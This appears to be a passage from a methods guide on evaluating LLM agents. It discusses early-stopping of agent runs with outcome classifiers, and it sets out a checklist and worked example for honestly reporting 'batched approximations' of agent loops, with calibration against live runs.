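*EarlyEval* runs the agent loop but sometimes stops it early. In one software-repair run of 45 steps, the agent made its only change to the code at step 23, and the rest was testing. An observer who knew the correct fix could have recorded a success at step 23.

The system uses two classifiers, one to predict success and one to predict failure, trained on finished runs by other agents. After each step, they score the run using features such as the number of edits, repeated actions, error messages and the text so far. If either confidence score is high enough, the system stops the run and records the predicted outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs early, and 95% of the predictions were right.

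The table shows tests on agents that the classifiers had not seen in training. TerminalBench has command-line tasks, and Toolathlon has tasks with many software tools.

| Benchmark and what was new | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average change in success rate | Rank correlation with full runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, new model | 26.0% | 32.7% | 1.1 points | 0.991 |
| TerminalBench, new model | 25.4% | 42.7% | 2.1 points | 0.959 |
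| TerminalBench, new agent program | 17.7% | 29.2% | 2.0 points | 0.994 |
| Toolathlon, new model | 23.0% | 44.1% | 0.9 points | 0.994 |

These changes are small partly because *EarlyEval* sets the confidence threshold for each benchmark at the lowest value that keeps the average change near 2 points. A looser threshold on SWE-bench Verified would save 63% of steps and change success rates by 4.1 points. The TerminalBench rankings also use only the failure classifier, because the success classifier was right just 69% of the time with a new agent program.

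Using the failure classifier alone biases scores downward, because it can count a run that would have succeeded as a failure, but never the reverse. On TerminalBench with new models, it lowered success rates by 2.0 points on average and by 4.6 points for OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.5, one of the top three agents. If an agent is unusually good at late recoveries, its score could drop even more, because the classifiers were trained on agents that usually failed from that position.

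*EarlyEval* is meant for repeated comparisons during development, and it recommends running agents to completion for final scores. It needs a set of finished runs on the same benchmark. A related system in *Divergent Paths* (2026) applies early stopping to training. On retail tasks from the successor to τ-bench, it cut training computation by up to 47%, and final success was within one standard deviation of normal training.

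Researchers who need an unbiased score can let a random share of the stopped runs finish and use them as calibration pairs. The predicted and actual outcomes then come from the same run, so they differ only if the prediction was wrong. But measuring a bias of one or two points still takes many finished runs, which reduces the savings.

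## How to report a batched approximation

Suppose the shop reports only that its agent settled 62% of refund requests correctly. The figure could come from live agents, from a model given documents that code had fetched, or from a model that wrote every episode itself. A reader who doesn't know which can't tell what the figure means for the shop's customers. A researcher who publishes a batched approximation therefore has to state which parts of the agent loop the study removed and what replaced them.

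### What a reader needs to know

The table lists eleven items. The last column marks the minimum that even a very small study should state.

| Item | Why a reader needs it | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Form of batching | Each form keeps, fixes or replaces different parts of the loop | Yes |
| Contents of each call | A different prompt or setting makes a different policy | |
| Source of the history | Models can react differently to their own text, another model's text and a record without mistakes | Yes |
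| Source of the observations | A recording doesn't respond to the model's action, and a simulator can invent facts | Yes |
| Whether one step's output enters the next step's input | If it doesn't, the model's mistakes can't carry over to later steps | |
| Order of updating | Agents that act at once can't respond to each other until the next round | If agents share a state |
| Stopping rule and failed calls | A fixed number of calls takes away the agent's choice of when to stop, and dropping failed calls can remove the hardest cases | |
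| Model version and endpoint | The same model name can give different answers on different days or through different services | Yes |
| Noise floor | Without it, ordinary variation between runs can look like an effect of batching | |
| Calibration pairs | They are the only direct evidence of the gap between batched and live results | Yes, even if there were none |
| Exact claim and its scope | The claim determines which of the possible errors matter | Yes |

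The easiest way to document the contents of a call is to publish one complete raw request of each kind, because a summary can leave out details that affect the model, such as hidden tags that the software adds. In some setups, such as GUIEvalKit's semi-online evaluation, a step's output determines whether it is included in the next step's input. The researcher then has to state the rule for including it.

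### What ODD+LLM covers

The closest existing standard comes from social simulation. Modellers use a template called ODD to describe simulations of many interacting agents in enough detail for someone else to rebuild them. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) extends the template to agents played by language models. Its temporal coupling item records whether the output of one step enters the input of the next, and in what form. The scheduling item records how long a step lasts, who acts when and in what order. Other items cover the exact model version, the endpoint and date of access, whether calls run one at a time or together, and what happens when the software can't read an answer.

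To test how much such details matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published simulation of how groups settle on a convention. The software repeatedly pairs up agents from a group of 24, and each agent in a pair picks one of two letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The original prompt describes the model as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. With that wording, 7 of 20 groups settled on M. When the prompt described the model as the player, all 20 groups settled on M, about three times as fast.

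Downes and colleagues used a different model from the original study, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the result is a warning for batched studies that ask a model what an agent would do instead of asking it to act. Six other changes made no detectable difference. One of them changed the scheduling by pairing the agents differently, and 11 of 20 groups then settled on M. With so few runs, the experiment can't show whether scheduling matters, so the reason to report it comes from other simulations, such as those of the snowdrift game.

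Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations. They scored each item from 0 (a reader would have to guess) to 2 (a reader could reproduce the choice exactly). Temporal coupling and scheduling averaged 1.73, so authors usually describe them. Items about the models, such as version, endpoint and settings, averaged only 0.48. Of the 27 applicable papers, 25 did not report how often the software failed to read an answer. One person did all the scoring, so these figures are rough.

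The score of 1.73 is also weak evidence about batched approximations, because the review included only simulations that carry some state from one step to the next. It excluded studies in which a model answers separate vignettes or questionnaires, the ones most likely to carry no state between steps.

ODD+LLM has no specific item for who wrote the history or for a comparison with live runs of the same agents. A researcher reporting a replay study could truthfully answer, for temporal coupling, that no output enters the next input, and never mention whether the recording came from a human clerk or an older model.

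### Benchmark, government and safety standards

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task design, outcome grading and the reporting of results. All ten benchmarks they assessed had limitations in reporting. The checklist is designed for agents that act in an environment, and none of its items covers an agent whose loop a researcher has replaced. Under the checklist, developers should still give quantitative evidence of how much any unavoidable limitation affects the results. Calibration pairs provide that evidence for a batched approximation.

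The checklist also includes comparisons with baselines, which batched studies need too. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because those tasks are impossible and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. If a batched study reduces each refund case to paying or refusing, a model that always gives the same answer could also score well.

Parra and Xie (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, discuss a problem closer to that of fixed phases. They point out that fixed software around a model sometimes makes decisions that are critical to a task, so the score doesn't measure the model alone. They recommend letting the model make those decisions and reading each score together with its scaffolding level, meaning how much the surrounding software decides. In the refund study, the code that fetches the rules makes such a decision.

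Government guidance on agents is more limited. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. It defines an agent as a system that runs in a loop, but excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results from its scope and refers readers to other documents, including Zhu and colleagues' checklist. Its general advice, such as to record the model version and provider and keep full logs, still applies to batched studies. It also describes as an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice, which every batched approximation raises.

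In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide called AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers agent systems as well as models. NIST's list of updates from early December shows no final version. Two public comments describe parts of the draft:

- The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) mentions provisions on the software around an agent, its budget and when an open-ended task should stop.
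- Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) mentions provisions on uncertainty, sharing transcripts and qualifying claims. The Princeton researchers want the guide to go further and require several runs of each task. They use five in their own work.

Neither comment mentions a provision for approximated agents. A separate NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns more generally that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on implicit assumptions and conflate different notions of performance. A researcher who presents batched success as live success relies on such an assumption and conflates two kinds of performance.

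Some standards for safety evaluations have items that a batched study could use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) has a 37-item checklist that includes testing extended interactions, explaining how a proxy relates to real-world safety and leaving a safety margin when extrapolating to deployment. All three apply to a batched approximation because it is a proxy for live runs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about whether the results came from a different model version than the one released. The template in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) includes offline and sandbox results, and the survey also recommends plotting success against the length of a run. Plotting this for both halves of the calibration pairs would show whether the gap between them grows with length.

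*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests of AI models. For some of its criteria, a developer can describe a group of tests with one general statement. But if they run most of the group live and one test as a batched approximation, that test needs its own description.

### A filled-in report

The shop could complete the eleven items as follows for an invented fixed-phase study of 2,100 refund requests. The results come from the invented calibration example.

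| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Form of batching | Fixed phases: plan, decide, judge. Code fetched the documents between the first two. |
| Contents of each call | Plan: system prompt and customer's message. Decide: the same, plus the plan, the order record and the refund rules. Judge: the decision, the order record and the rules. The online files contain one raw request of each kind. |
| Source of the history | The model wrote the plan. Code assembled everything else. |
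| Source of the observations | Code read the shop's real database and rules. It fetched the same two documents for every request, whatever the plan said, and could not follow a link to a second order. |
| Output to next input | The plan entered the deciding call but did not affect what code fetched. |
| Order of updating | Not applicable, because the requests shared no state. |
| Stopping rule and failed calls | Every batched case took three calls. Live runs ended with the agent's final answer or after 20 turns. The software repeated a failed call once and counted a second failure as a failed case, which happened four times. |
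| Model version and endpoint | Model X, version of 3 November 2026. Batched calls went through the provider's batch service and live runs through its ordinary one, both between 10 and 14 November. |
| Noise floor | Two live runs of the same request disagreed in 14% of cases and two batched runs in 10%, an average of 12%. A batched and a live run disagreed in 20%. |
| Calibration pairs | 100 requests, drawn at random. Success was 60% batched and 48% live, a gap of 12 points (95% interval 4 to 20). Batched success on the other 2,000 requests was 62%. |
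| Claim and scope | With this model and prompt, a live agent would settle about 49% of the shop's October requests correctly (95% interval 41% to 57%). The study supports no claim about other prompts or about how agents behave over a long conversation. |

The claim gives the corrected success rate, but the raw 62% is there for anyone who wants to check the correction.

Readers can see from the entry on observations, but not from the claim alone, that the average gap of 12 points may combine an underestimate on requests that involve a second order with a larger overestimate on the rest. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends that benchmarks produce diagnostic results as well as an average. The shop could report the gap separately for requests with one order and requests with two.

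The endpoint entry lists different services for the batched and live runs, so the shop can't say that the missing loop caused the whole 12-point gap. The corrected 49% is still valid for agents that use the ordinary service, because the correction depends only on the total gap.

### Sentences that claim too much

Readers can still misunderstand a report that includes every item if the main text describes a batched result as something agents did. Each sentence in the middle column below is a stronger claim than its study design can support.

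| Design | Overclaim | What the study supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed steps | Agents skip the refund rules 20% of the time. | When shown a clerk's recorded history up to the order lookup, the model chose not to fetch the rules 20% of the time. |
| Single-call episode | Agents reach a deal in 94% of negotiations. | When one model wrote both sides of the negotiation, 94% of its scripts ended in a deal. |
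| Fixed phases | Reminding agents to read the rules has no effect. | The reminder did not change the model's success rate when code had already supplied the rules. |

The 94% figure is correct for the Sotopia scripts, but it is far higher than the rate for separate agents. The last overclaim could harm the shop the most, because the shop might drop a reminder that works.

Cautious wording doesn't solve the problem. "Agents may skip the refund rules about 20% of the time" sounds more modest than the first overclaim, but it still doesn't mention the recording. The corrected sentences work because they state what input the model had when it answered.

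This information also belongs in the title and abstract, because many people read nothing else. "Do refund agents follow the rules?" is a misleading title for the fixed-phase study, while "Does a language model follow refund rules when code supplies the documents?" is accurate and not much longer. The abstract should give the form of batching, the source of the history, the number of live runs, even if it is zero, and the gap next to any batched success rate. Retry rules and access dates can stay in the methods section.

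The naming-game simulation illustrates the risk of putting a decisive detail where readers may miss it. The original paper states in its main text that the model answers as an outside observer, but Downes and colleagues argue that a reader could easily overlook this. They did not test how often readers do.

### How much a small study should report

Long checklists can burden a student or a small team. ODD+LLM has 50 items, by its own count, for a simulation with one model and one kind of call, although Downes and colleagues expect a simple study to fit on a page. Existing benchmarks also fall well short of the longer lists. In an example assessment in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the AIR 2024 benchmark fully met 7 of the 37 checklist items and partly met another 15.

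Downes and colleagues needed only a configuration file and a results section to document their own study, but they have not measured how much work this would take other authors or shown that their template helps readers rebuild a simulation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not say which of its recommendations evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

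For batched approximations, though, most of the burden comes from the noise floor and the calibration pairs, the only items that require extra runs. The other nine items are choices the researcher has already made or results already in the logs, and a published raw request covers several of them. Researchers running a small study can reasonably skip the extra runs if they say so and limit their claim to the calls they made. Even a small study needs to report the form of batching and the source of the history, because both are easy to state and readers can't work them out from the results.

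The minimum set fits in a short paragraph, as in this example for an invented replay study with no live runs:

> This study used replayed steps and no live runs. A language model (Model X, version of 3 November 2026, through the provider's batch service) read 500 decision points from a human clerk's logs. The logs supplied every earlier action and result, regardless of the model's previous answers. The results show how often the model chose the clerk's next action, not how often an agent would settle a refund correctly.
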